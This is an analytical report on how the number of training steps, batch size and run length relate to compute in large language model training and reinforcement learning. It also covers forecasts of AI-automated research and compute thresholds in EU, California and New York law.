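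The two DeepSeek-V4 models come closer to a controlled comparison, since they share most of their recipe and trained on about the same amount of text. Pro used four times as much compute as Flash but probably took fewer steps, because its batches were larger. Before any post-training, Pro scored 55.2 and Flash scored 30.1 on a test of factual recall. Most of Pro's other gains were much smaller, and it did slightly worse on two of four mathematics tests. A larger model can therefore be much better, at least at recalling facts, without training for more steps.

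Small models sometimes train for more steps than larger ones. Arcee also trained Trinity Nano, which has 1 billion active parameters, on 10 trillion tokens in batches of 17 million and later 34 million tokens. The run took at least 300,000 steps, more than twice as many as Trinity Large, and used less than a twentieth of the compute.

### More steps, larger batches or larger models

Training compute grew about 120-fold from GPT-3 to Llama 3. The model became 2.3 times larger, the average batch became 4.4 times larger, and the run took 12 times as many steps. Because these factors multiply, their shares are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the extra steps account for about half of the growth.

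The newer mixture-of-experts models scaled differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 31 times as much compute as GPT-3 despite having 72% fewer active parameters, because its average batch was about 31 times as large and it trained for 3.5 times as many steps. From DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, compute roughly tripled, as active parameters grew by a factor of 1.3, batch size by 1.5 and steps by 1.4.

The answer therefore changes over the period. Since 2020, developers have increased tokens far more than model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, and since Llama 3 they have relied more on large batches to process those tokens. Each later model in the table seems to have taken less than half as many steps as Llama 3.

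### Batches beyond the measured laws

The batch-size laws from small experiments can be applied to each model's token count. Zhang and colleagues' figure is an upper limit on efficient batch size, not an estimate of the best size.

| Model | Largest batch used | Step Law | Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 million | 2.1 million | 4.4 million | 6.8 million |
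| Llama 3 405B | 16 million | 20 million | 29 million | 104 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 million | 19 million | 27 million | 99 million |
| Kimi K2 | 67 million | 20 million | 28 million | 102 million |
| Trinity Large | 134 million | 21 million | 29 million | 109 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 million | 30 million | 40 million | 172 million |

The batch sizes used for GPT-3 and Llama 3 are close to the Step Law's values. The later models used batches three to six times larger than those values and two to five times larger than Zhang and colleagues' limit. If that limit applied to them, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about 20% more tokens than with a batch at the limit, and Trinity Large up to 60% more. But under DeepSeek's rule, only Trinity Large's batch is too large.

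The first two laws probably overstate the waste, because they come from dense models trained with Adam or AdamW. Kimi K2, Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon or a variant of it, and Sirovatka and colleagues cite Muon's larger critical batch size as a reason for choosing it. The mixture-of-experts design also reduces the batch each expert sees. Trinity Large sends each token to 4 of 256 experts, so an average expert processes about 2.1 million of the 134 million tokens in a batch, fewer than GPT-3 processed per step.

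Hardware also influences the choice of batch size. Arcee raised Trinity Large's batch size after 4.9 trillion tokens "to improve throughput", and doubled Trinity Nano's when it moved the run from 256 to 512 GPUs. A published batch size therefore reflects the available cluster as well as the developer's view of what is best for learning.

Li, Bu and Xu noted that developers mostly choose these batch size increases by rule of thumb, and derived a schedule to replace them. If the learning rate stays constant for 90% of the run and then falls to zero, their formula sets the batch size at about half its average at the start and 2.3 times its average at the end. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, such schedules made training 6% to 15% more compute-efficient. They also lowered the loss when the numbers of steps and tokens were both fixed, so even those two totals together do not determine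 the loss.

### What the records leave out

Ten runs are too few to separate the effects of steps, data and compute, which tend to rise together. DeepSeek reports that, before post-training, V4-Flash beats V3.2 on most tests with about a third as many active parameters. V4-Flash took at least 1.7 times as many steps as the original V3, but it also trained on more than twice as much text, with a new architecture and a new optimizer. The result is therefore only weak evidence that steps matter more than compute. DeepSeek attributes the gains to the architecture, better data and improved training methods.

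The sample is also unrepresentative. OpenAI and Google published batch sizes for GPT-3 and PaLM, but the developers of today's leading closed models do not publish theirs. Some open-weight developers also withhold them, and Li, Bu and Xu found no numerical batch schedule for Alibaba's recent Qwen models. The reports also give only the batch size the developer chose. Without a second run at another batch size, nobody can tell how much a large batch reduced the model's quality.

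### How long runs last

Lucas Atkins of Arcee told VentureBeat that Trinity Large's pretraining took 33 days on Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 20 seconds per step. Atkins estimated that the previous generation of chips would have taken two to three months. The number of steps would have been the same, but each would have lasted 37 to 56 seconds.

The result for DeepSeek-V3 is almost the same. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. R1-Zero started from V3, so V3's pretraining took about 2.7 million GPU-hours. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, that is 54 days, or 19 seconds per step. At 20 seconds per step, Llama 3's 1.2 million steps would have taken more than nine months.

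Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 models, each among the five largest by compute when it was released. On that trend, runs would reach about nine months in 2027, which is roughly the length beyond which Epoch expects runs to stop making economic sense. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) gave the original argument for this limit, which is that very long runs lose out to runs that start later with better chips and algorithms.

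Epoch also attributes about a third of the growth in compute to longer runs. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, this share appears beside growth in compute of 4.8 times a year since 2020. The two growth rates do not support it:

ln 1.4 / ln 4.8 = 0.34 / 1.57 = 21%.

Suppose training time grew by a factor of 1.5 a year and compute by a factor of 4.1, the values within Epoch's ranges that give run length the largest share. Even then, longer runs would account for 29% of the growth in compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

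The figure of a third probably comes from an older Epoch AI breakdown, which starts in 2018. In that analysis, training time grew by 1.53 times a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. The share due to training time is then

ln 1.53 / (ln 1.53 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.41) = 0.43 / 1.29 = 33%.

The claim is therefore about right for the period since 2018, but a fifth is a better estimate for the period since 2020. Part of the difference may also come from the choice of models, because the number of chips accounted for a larger share when Epoch looked only at the top five.

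Neither percentage measures growth in the number of steps, since a run can also last longer because each step does more work.

### Waiting for answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, each round of training has to wait while the model writes its answers token by token. Pretraining avoids this wait because a model can process all the positions in an existing text at once (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*).

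Suppose the longest answer in each round has 100,000 tokens and the model generates 50 tokens a second. That answer takes about 33 minutes, so a thousand strictly sequential rounds take about 23 days, not counting grading and updates. A thousand pretraining steps at 20 seconds each take less than six hours. Extra chips can generate more answers at the same time, but beyond a certain point they do not make the longest answer finish sooner.

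Published runs have used several thousand training steps. According to Epoch AI, R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. They normally limited each response, including its reasoning, to about 14,300 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, generating a response of that length at each of the 7,400 steps would take almost 25 days if each step had to wait for the one before.

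Epoch puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at a fifth of its pretraining compute, about five times the share that Khatri and colleagues give. Epoch also estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pretraining. Growth that fast cannot last once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total budget, but it makes serial time in this stage more important than the early runs suggest.

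### Overlapping the rounds

Developers shorten the wait with asynchronous training, in which some chips keep generating answers while others update the model. Khatri and colleagues compared two versions. In one, the model writes a large set of answers, which the training chips split into eight batches for eight successive updates. In the other, called PipelineRL, the model writes answers continuously. The training chips send out new weights after every update, and the model uses them to continue its half-finished answers. The training chips pause if they get too far ahead of the chips generating answers.

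Both versions reached about the same final performance, but PipelineRL needed less compute to reach it because fewer chips sat idle. PipelineRL worked best when the trainers could run up to eight steps ahead. In the example with 33-minute answers, eight updates per answer would cut the time for 1,000 updates from 23 days to about three, if the trainers could finish an update every four minutes.

The cost is that the model learns from answers written partly by older versions of itself. Training software corrects for this by weighting each answer, or each token, by how much more likely the new model is to produce it than the old one was. A few very large weights can then dominate an update. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes the result as a smaller effective batch, which can be calculated with a standard formula:

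effective batch = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If 990 of 1,000 answers have a weight of 1 and the other ten have a weight of 100, the effective batch size is about 39 answers. The paper recommends basing the learning rate on this number instead of the nominal batch size. Khatri and colleagues' recipe, ScaleRL, limits the problem by capping the weights.

Running separate chains of updates in parallel can also save time. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then trained a single model to imitate them all. The specialists do not depend on one another, so they can train at the same time, but the final imitation stage cannot start until they are finished.

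### Batch size and step count in reinforcement learning

The most direct evidence on using fewer updates with larger batches comes from Li and colleagues at Tencent. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics problems until it scored about 77% on problems from two years of a competition. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the training method, GRPO, rewarded those that scored above the average of the eight. They kept the hardware the same and doubled the learning rate when they quadrupled the batch size.

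| Answers per update | Updates | Total answers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Raising the batch size from 1,024 to 8,192 answers per update cut the number of updates from 120 to 15 without increasing the total number of answers. Larger batches needed 1.6 times as many answers. Pretraining follows a similar pattern. There was no clear minimum number of updates even at the largest batch size, since doubling the batch from 16,384 to 32,768 answers still halved the number of updates.

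The location of the turning point is approximate because Li and colleagues tested each model only at intervals. At the tests used for the comparison, the run with 2,048 answers per update scored 76.7% and the run with 16,384 scored 79.6%, so part of the apparent 1.6-fold penalty may reflect the timing of the tests. The effect of batch size also depends on the learning rate. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, training needed 67% more answers.

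Larger batches also saved time on the same chips, which rarely happens in pretraining once the hardware is busy. When a chip writes only a few answers at once, it spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory. Writing more answers together spreads that loading time across them. In a second experiment with a different model and method, collecting four times as many answers took only 1.74 times as long, but doubling the batch roughly doubled the time each update took.

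Khatri and colleagues studied much longer runs. They fitted the model's success rate, *R*, to an S-shaped curve in compute,

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*b*),

where *R*₀ is the starting rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the compute at which half the gain has appeared and *b* sets the steepness. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run predicted the result at 100,000 well. Total compute is therefore a good guide to progress within one recipe, but there the number of steps rises along with it.

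In Khatri and colleagues' runs, smaller batches did better at first, but larger ones reached a higher ceiling despite fewer updates for the same compute. With small batches, scores on separate tests also stopped improving while success on problems like those in the training set continued to rise. These results don't support the idea that more updates are better in themselves. They also go beyond Li and colleagues' finding that models learn equally well from the same number of answers across a range of batch sizes. Li and colleagues' runs needed fewer than 200,000 answers to reach the target, while Khatri and colleagues' longest run used more than 5 million, so Li and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show a difference in the ceiling.

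## Forecasting models that limit training time

Passing signals through a model's layers causes an unavoidable delay of a few milliseconds per training step, thousands of times less than the 20 seconds or so that each step takes in recent large runs. Forecasters have used this delay to calculate the largest training run that any number of chips could finish in time. They have also estimated how long a run can be before it is no longer worth starting. Both limits allow much larger runs than today's. Training time matters more in forecasts of AI systems that improve AI, where several new models may have to be trained one after another within a year.

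### The latency wall

Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph derived the physical limit in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*. At twenty tokens per parameter, a model with *N* parameters trains on 20*N* tokens, which takes 20*N*/*B* steps. As in Epoch's estimate of the shortest possible step, each one takes at least 4 × layers × latency, where latency is the minimum delay per matrix multiplication. The run can finish in time only if

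(20*N*/*B*) × 4 × layers × latency ≤ time,

which rearranges to

*N* ≤ (time × *B*) / (80 × layers × latency).

The latency has two parts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a floor of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100 chip, however small the matrices, and they allowed about as much again for sending the result to other chips. That makes 9 microseconds. Epoch AI combines this with a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and three months, or 7.9 million seconds:

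*N* ≤ (7.9 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10⁶) / (80 × 120 × 9 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁴,

or about 400 trillion parameters. The run would take 1.8 billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each. Its compute would be 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is the latency wall. The formula has no term for the number of chips or their speed, so buying more or faster chips does not move it.

Because compute grows with the square of the parameter count *N*, doubling the batch size or the time allowed raises the compute limit fourfold, and doubling the number of layers or the latency lowers it fourfold. The inputs are for models with a few hundred billion parameters, and a model a thousand times larger would probably have more layers and a larger batch. Using the models that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that the number of layers grows as *N*^0.27. They also conjectured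 that the critical batch size grows as *N*^(1/3). A thousandfold increase in *N* would then mean about 6.5 times as many layers and a batch ten times larger, and their effects on the limit would nearly cancel.

If the batch grows faster, they don't cancel. Putting Zhang and colleagues' batch-size law into the formula, with the same rule for layers, moves the wall to about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. That calculation uses batches of 3 billion tokens, hundreds of times larger than any in their experiments. The wall's position depends heavily on this law, which nobody has tested at such scales.

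### The earlier loss of efficiency

Long before the wall, chips start to spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A larger run in the same three months needs more chips, which must divide each matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. Multiplying two square matrices with sides of length *d* takes about *d*³ operations but moves only about *d*² numbers, so smaller pieces require moving more data per operation. An H100 needs pieces with sides of roughly 900 to keep its arithmetic units busy. Links between servers are slower than the chip's own memory, so they require much larger pieces.

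Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that training on H100 servers stops being efficient at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, where efficient means that utilization is at least 80% of what a single chip can sustain. A training run of that size would occupy roughly 5 million H100s for three months at 50% utilization. A developer could train beyond this threshold by buying more chips and accepting that each does less work, but this is not possible at the latency wall.

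Their simulations, together with one result from Epoch AI, show how better hardware or larger batches would move this efficiency limit for dense models:

| Change from the H100 baseline | Efficient training ends at (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size follows Zhang and colleagues' law | 3 × 10³⁰ |
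| Batch size follows DeepSeek's rule | 3 × 10³³ |

Under Zhang and colleagues' law, faster batch growth therefore raises the limit about a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper also gives the figure 3 × 10³⁰, but as the scale at which latency alone starts to reduce efficiency under the original assumptions, about a ninth of the wall.

### Rechecking the inputs

Newer chips do not automatically help. In the paper's approximate formula for servers that keep weights in ordinary memory, the efficiency limit is proportional to

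(network bandwidth)⁴ × (memory bandwidth)² / (arithmetic speed)⁴.

From A100 to H100 servers, arithmetic speed roughly tripled while both kinds of bandwidth about doubled, so the limit fell slightly. A new generation that doubled all three would raise the limit fourfold. Linking many more chips at high speed has a bigger effect, because each copy of the model can then fit in the chips' small, fast internal memory. Latency then becomes the main constraint, and according to Epoch AI, it has improved the least of these measures since 2017.

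Model designs have changed more than latency has. The original batch of 4 million tokens is far below the 94 million that DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached, but the model also trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter instead of 20. This matters because the wall is really a limit on tokens:

*D* ≤ (time × *B*) / (4 × layers × latency).

A smaller model that trains on the same number of tokens reaches this limit with less compute.

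The latency itself may be too optimistic. In a study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI counted four multiplications per layer in each direction and estimated that each would take about 50 microseconds in a cluster of 300 million H100s, because results have to pass between servers. That makes 400 microseconds per layer for each step, compared with 36 in the original calculation. Changing these inputs while keeping 120 layers and three months gives:

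| Inputs | Latency wall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Batch of 94 million tokens | 9 × 10³³ |
| 400 microseconds per layer | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 670 tokens per active parameter | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| All three | 2 × 10³⁰ |

The last figure is a tenth of the original but still about 200,000 times DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute. Larger models would probably have more layers as well as larger batches, so this figure is only a rough guide.

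The paper assumes twenty training tokens for every parameter, active or not. At a fixed batch size, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to one expert in *E* therefore hits the wall at 1/*E* of the compute of a dense model. Sparsity raises the wall only if it lets the batch grow by more than a factor of √*E*. Trinity Large uses 4 of 256 experts, a ratio of 64, so its batch would have to be more than eight times the baseline of 4 million tokens. It was 33 times the baseline, although the Muon optimizer may account for part of that.

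### When a long run stops being worthwhile

Developers could raise the wall ninefold by training for nine months instead of three. But very long runs are outperformed by runs that start later with better chips and algorithms, and Sevilla and colleagues calculated how long a run can be before this happens.

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed finishing date, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g* per year. A run of length *T* has to start *T* years before the finishing date, when each dollar buys less by a factor of *e*^(−*gT*). The total computing is therefore proportional to

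*T* × *e*^(−*gT*),

which is greatest when *T* = 1/*g*. Hardware alone improved at a rate of 0.281, which gives 3.6 years. Better algorithms add 0.541 to the rate and rising budgets add 1.03, because waiting also gives the developer more money to spend.

| What improves while the developer waits | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
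| The same, but the developer can add chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the last case in May 2026. A developer who can add chips during a run has less reason to wait for a bigger budget, but the run still uses the algorithms chosen at the start.

Epoch AI later updated the growth rates. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, the best length for a training run is 1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) years, or 8.6 months (confidence interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, training runs would reach that length in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Epoch left out rising budgets, arguing that developers can add new chips partway through a run. But the case from May 2026 shows that budgets still matter when algorithms improve too. With Epoch's newer rates and the budget growth from 2022, the formula from that case gives a best length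 of about 6.6 months.

The optimum is also quite flat. In the simple model, a run half the optimal length achieves 82% of the maximum, and one twice the optimal length achieves 74%. A developer could reasonably choose a run of four or fifteen months for other reasons, such as a product launch or the risk of hardware failures. But Min's extrapolated run of 22.6 years would be far too long under any of these assumptions.

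The model includes total compute but not the number of sequential steps that fit into the run. Shortening a run while keeping its compute the same requires more chips, and eventually larger batches that waste data. This favours somewhat longer runs than the formula gives. Renting chips favours shorter runs, because a developer can wait until near the deadline and then rent many at once, provided the work can be divided among them.

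### Latency beside power, chips and data

Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, using several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The study concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint and chip production next. Its lowest estimate for the latency limit is above its highest for the power limit. The low end of the latency range is less certain, however, because developers who train on far more than twenty tokens per parameter reach the latency limit sooner. They would also use up the available text sooner, so data might still limit them before latency does.

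Power shortages could make latency more important by forcing developers to spread a training run across distant sites. Epoch considered data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and combining the gradients takes two trips round it, so each update needs at least 110 milliseconds. That allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run could still reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

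Sending the gradients takes longer than the signal delay. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, Epoch estimated that sending them over a single modern network switch would take almost 5 seconds per update, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Using more and better switches could raise that limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030.

DiLoCo reduces this delay by having each site take many local steps between exchanges. With the 32 steps that Min used, a 5-second exchange would add only about 0.16 seconds per step. Each site works through its own smaller batches between exchanges, but it still has to make its updates one after another.

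### Retraining during rapid AI progress

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and then improve their own software faster and faster, without needing more chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. One objection is that a new training algorithm doesn't improve AI systems until a developer trains one with it. If training each generation takes months, the feedback cannot speed up as much as it would in a forecasting model that leaves out this delay.

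Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined this question in two ways. The theoretical argument starts from an estimate that, without retraining, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If models must be retrained, the developer also has to halve the training time. A sixth doubling of efficiency allows this if the developer uses it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of training a better one. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. Retraining has a much larger effect in an extreme scenario where one doubling would otherwise have been enough, because it raises the number to two.

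Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model. It starts with an AI system that took 10²⁹ FLOP to train and can fully automate AI research. Software efficiency initially doubles in about a month, roughly ten times faster than in 2025. The model calculates how long capabilities take to reach infinity, which stands in for a real but unknown limit.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
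|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion two to three and a half times longer, compared with 20% longer in the theoretical argument. The results differ because the theory assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, whereas in the spreadsheet the first run is still long when research is already ten times faster. Forethought concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless developers have already shortened runs to about a month or can make large improvements without retraining.

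The exact durations deserve little weight. Effective training compute grows 13-fold in the first 200 days in Forethought's table, but 100-fold in the accompanying text. The spreadsheet also adds new training to the original run's total, as though developers continued training the same model. Starting from scratch would discard that earlier training, so the delay could be longer.

### Can developers shorten the runs?

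Forethought's theoretical result depends on developers being able to train in less time. If they can't divide the work enough, retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more, according to the research note. The latency formula gives a rough check. At twenty tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP trains a model with 29 trillion parameters on 580 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a batch of about 154 million tokens, so the run takes 3.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days would require each step to take no more than 2.3 seconds on average.

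The rule for layers gives about 380 layers, so even with the pessimistic delay of 400 microseconds per layer, the shortest possible step is about 0.15 seconds. Latency would therefore allow a run about 15 times shorter, or just under a week. The pace in Forethought's argument could rise about 15-fold, with nearly four halvings of training time, before latency prevented further shortening. Data movement would make training inefficient before then.

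Better algorithms could lower this floor further. An algorithm that halves the number of tokens needed also halves the number of steps at the same batch size. An algorithm that gives the same ability with a smaller model mainly shortens each step, which stops helping once latency takes up most of each step's time. Optimizers that work well with large batches, such as Muon, would reduce the number of steps. But if an ability needs a long chain of updates, as in the small staircase networks, shortening the run could prevent the model from acquiring it.

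Developers can also improve an existing model without repeating its pretraining. Forethought mentions better prompts, better use of tools, cheaper ways of running the model and possibly fine-tuning. Some of these take effect almost immediately, but reinforcement learning has serial delays, such as the time needed to write long answers. Researchers can also look for better algorithms while the next model trains. The note's theoretical argument leaves out this overlap, so it overstates the delay.

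### Training time in AI Futures and GATE

In its December 2025 update, AI Futures (2025) described a model that forecasts when AI will automate coding, then automate AI research, and finally reach superintelligence. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It estimates the effective compute needed to fully automate coding by extrapolating results from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks would take a person.

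In the model, a software improvement raises effective compute immediately, without waiting for a training run. The model accounts for research labour being hard to divide, so adding many more coders speeds up research much less than proportionally, but it doesn't apply a similar limit to optimizer steps. One author wrote in a footnote that serial speed bottlenecks need more thought and that the model assumes a shortage of compute for experiments will be the main constraint.

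*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's economic model, which also uses effective compute. The amount of compute used to train AI models and the amount used to run them determine what share of tasks AI can automate. Neither quantity measures how many sequential steps the training took, so run length could affect the forecast only by changing how much training compute is available. GATE does include costs that slow the expansion of computing capacity, but these represent delays in investment and construction.

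Epoch AI's projections of how many models will exceed given amounts of training compute include training duration as an input but leave out limits on sequential training steps. In these projections, a longer run yields more FLOP from the same chips, regardless of batch size.

### Effect on forecast dates

A forecast that leaves out training time can still get its dates right. Developers have always had to train each new model, so a forecast that extrapolates past progress already includes a typical training delay. The omission affects the dates only if that delay grows, or stays the same while everything else speeds up.

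*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) proposes a model in which the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Longer training runs account for about a fifth of the growth in compute since 2020. If runs stopped getting longer, progress under this model would be about 21% slower, and a task length expected in three years would take about 3.8 years. This is an upper estimate of the slowdown, because developers could use more chips instead, and because the model also includes compute for experiments, which does not depend on the length of the largest run.

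A delay of nine or ten months is small beside other uncertainties in these forecasts. AI Futures' central forecast for a superhuman coder, a demanding version of automated coding, is December 2031. This is three to five years later than its previous model gave, mostly because the new model represents the automation of research differently. With the other author's settings, replacing an accelerating trend in task length with a steady exponential one delays automated coding by five years. AI Futures reports that GATE, with its median settings, forecasts artificial general intelligence in 2034. A delay of a few months would matter little there too.

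Training time could matter much more after AI has automated research. With one author's settings, AI Futures' model gives a 26% chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. Forethought's spreadsheet suggests that an intelligence explosion that would otherwise take five months would take 16 if most software improvements required a new training run of about 100 days, which would rule out many of the fastest cases. The two models define their start and end points differently, so AI Futures' durations can't simply be multiplied by Forethought's slowdown. How much the 26% should fall depends mainly on how short training runs are by then and how much developers can improve a model without retraining it.

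## Compute thresholds in law, tested against this evidence

Lawmakers, like most forecasters, measure training by total operations. The European Union, California and New York impose duties on developers whose models took more than a fixed amount of computing to train. These thresholds don't depend on the number of optimizer steps or how long the run lasted, so they can treat two models alike even if one is more capable. For the runs developers have reason to carry out, though, this error is much smaller than the errors caused by better algorithms and reinforcement learning.

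### Three laws and their status

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). These duties began in August 2025 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). EU officials can raise or lower the threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

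The two state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times as high. California's SB 53 has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

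| Law | Threshold | Start of duties | Examples of duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Publish safety information, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 72 hours |

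Both states define a "large" developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In New York, large developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

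The first such threshold was in a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), another order, from December 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. The state thresholds may therefore not last. Federal law could also change. In October 2026 Congress had a proposal called the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was circulating its own draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft much weaker.

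### What goes into the total

The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model by its "quantity of computing power" in integer or floating-point operations. The total covers the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes later. A recital to the EU Act takes a similar approach and also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data.

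Neither total records the number of training steps or how long training took. Even the chip-hours method in the Commission's 2025 guidelines can give a short run on many chips the same total as a long run on few. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare compute to the distance a car has travelled. The comparison also fits here, because distance alone doesn't show how long the journey took.

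Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that only pretraining compute should count toward a threshold. They said that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. They also said that many companies may fine-tune the same model, which would make a running total impractical. Their argument is much weaker now that reinforcement learning can take a substantial share of compute.

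DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual formula, 3% below the European threshold of 10²⁵. If DeepSeek then used another 3.75% of that amount for reinforcement learning, the share that Khatri and colleagues gave for R1-Zero, the total would be just over the threshold. DeepSeek's large batches probably made training somewhat less efficient, but whether the model is over the threshold depends on what counts towards the total.

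### The case for a first filter

Regulators need to decide which models to examine before release. Heim and Koessler point out that a model's training compute can be known early enough for this. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and cloud providers can check it without learning how the model works. Test results come later, and nobody can count a model's users before release. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

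Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do and an even rougher one to the harm it might cause. They would use compute to pick out models for closer review, then use tests and risk assessments to decide which safeguards each one needs. Pistillo and colleagues also describe the compute threshold as a filter and want regulators to be able to update it.

Heim and Koessler add that a threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute will generally get a weaker model. That holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. But the experiments on batch size suggest that a developer might evade a threshold by taking more steps, which can sometimes reach the same loss with less compute.

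### Criticisms and replies

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker also gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, which has 8 billion parameters and easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

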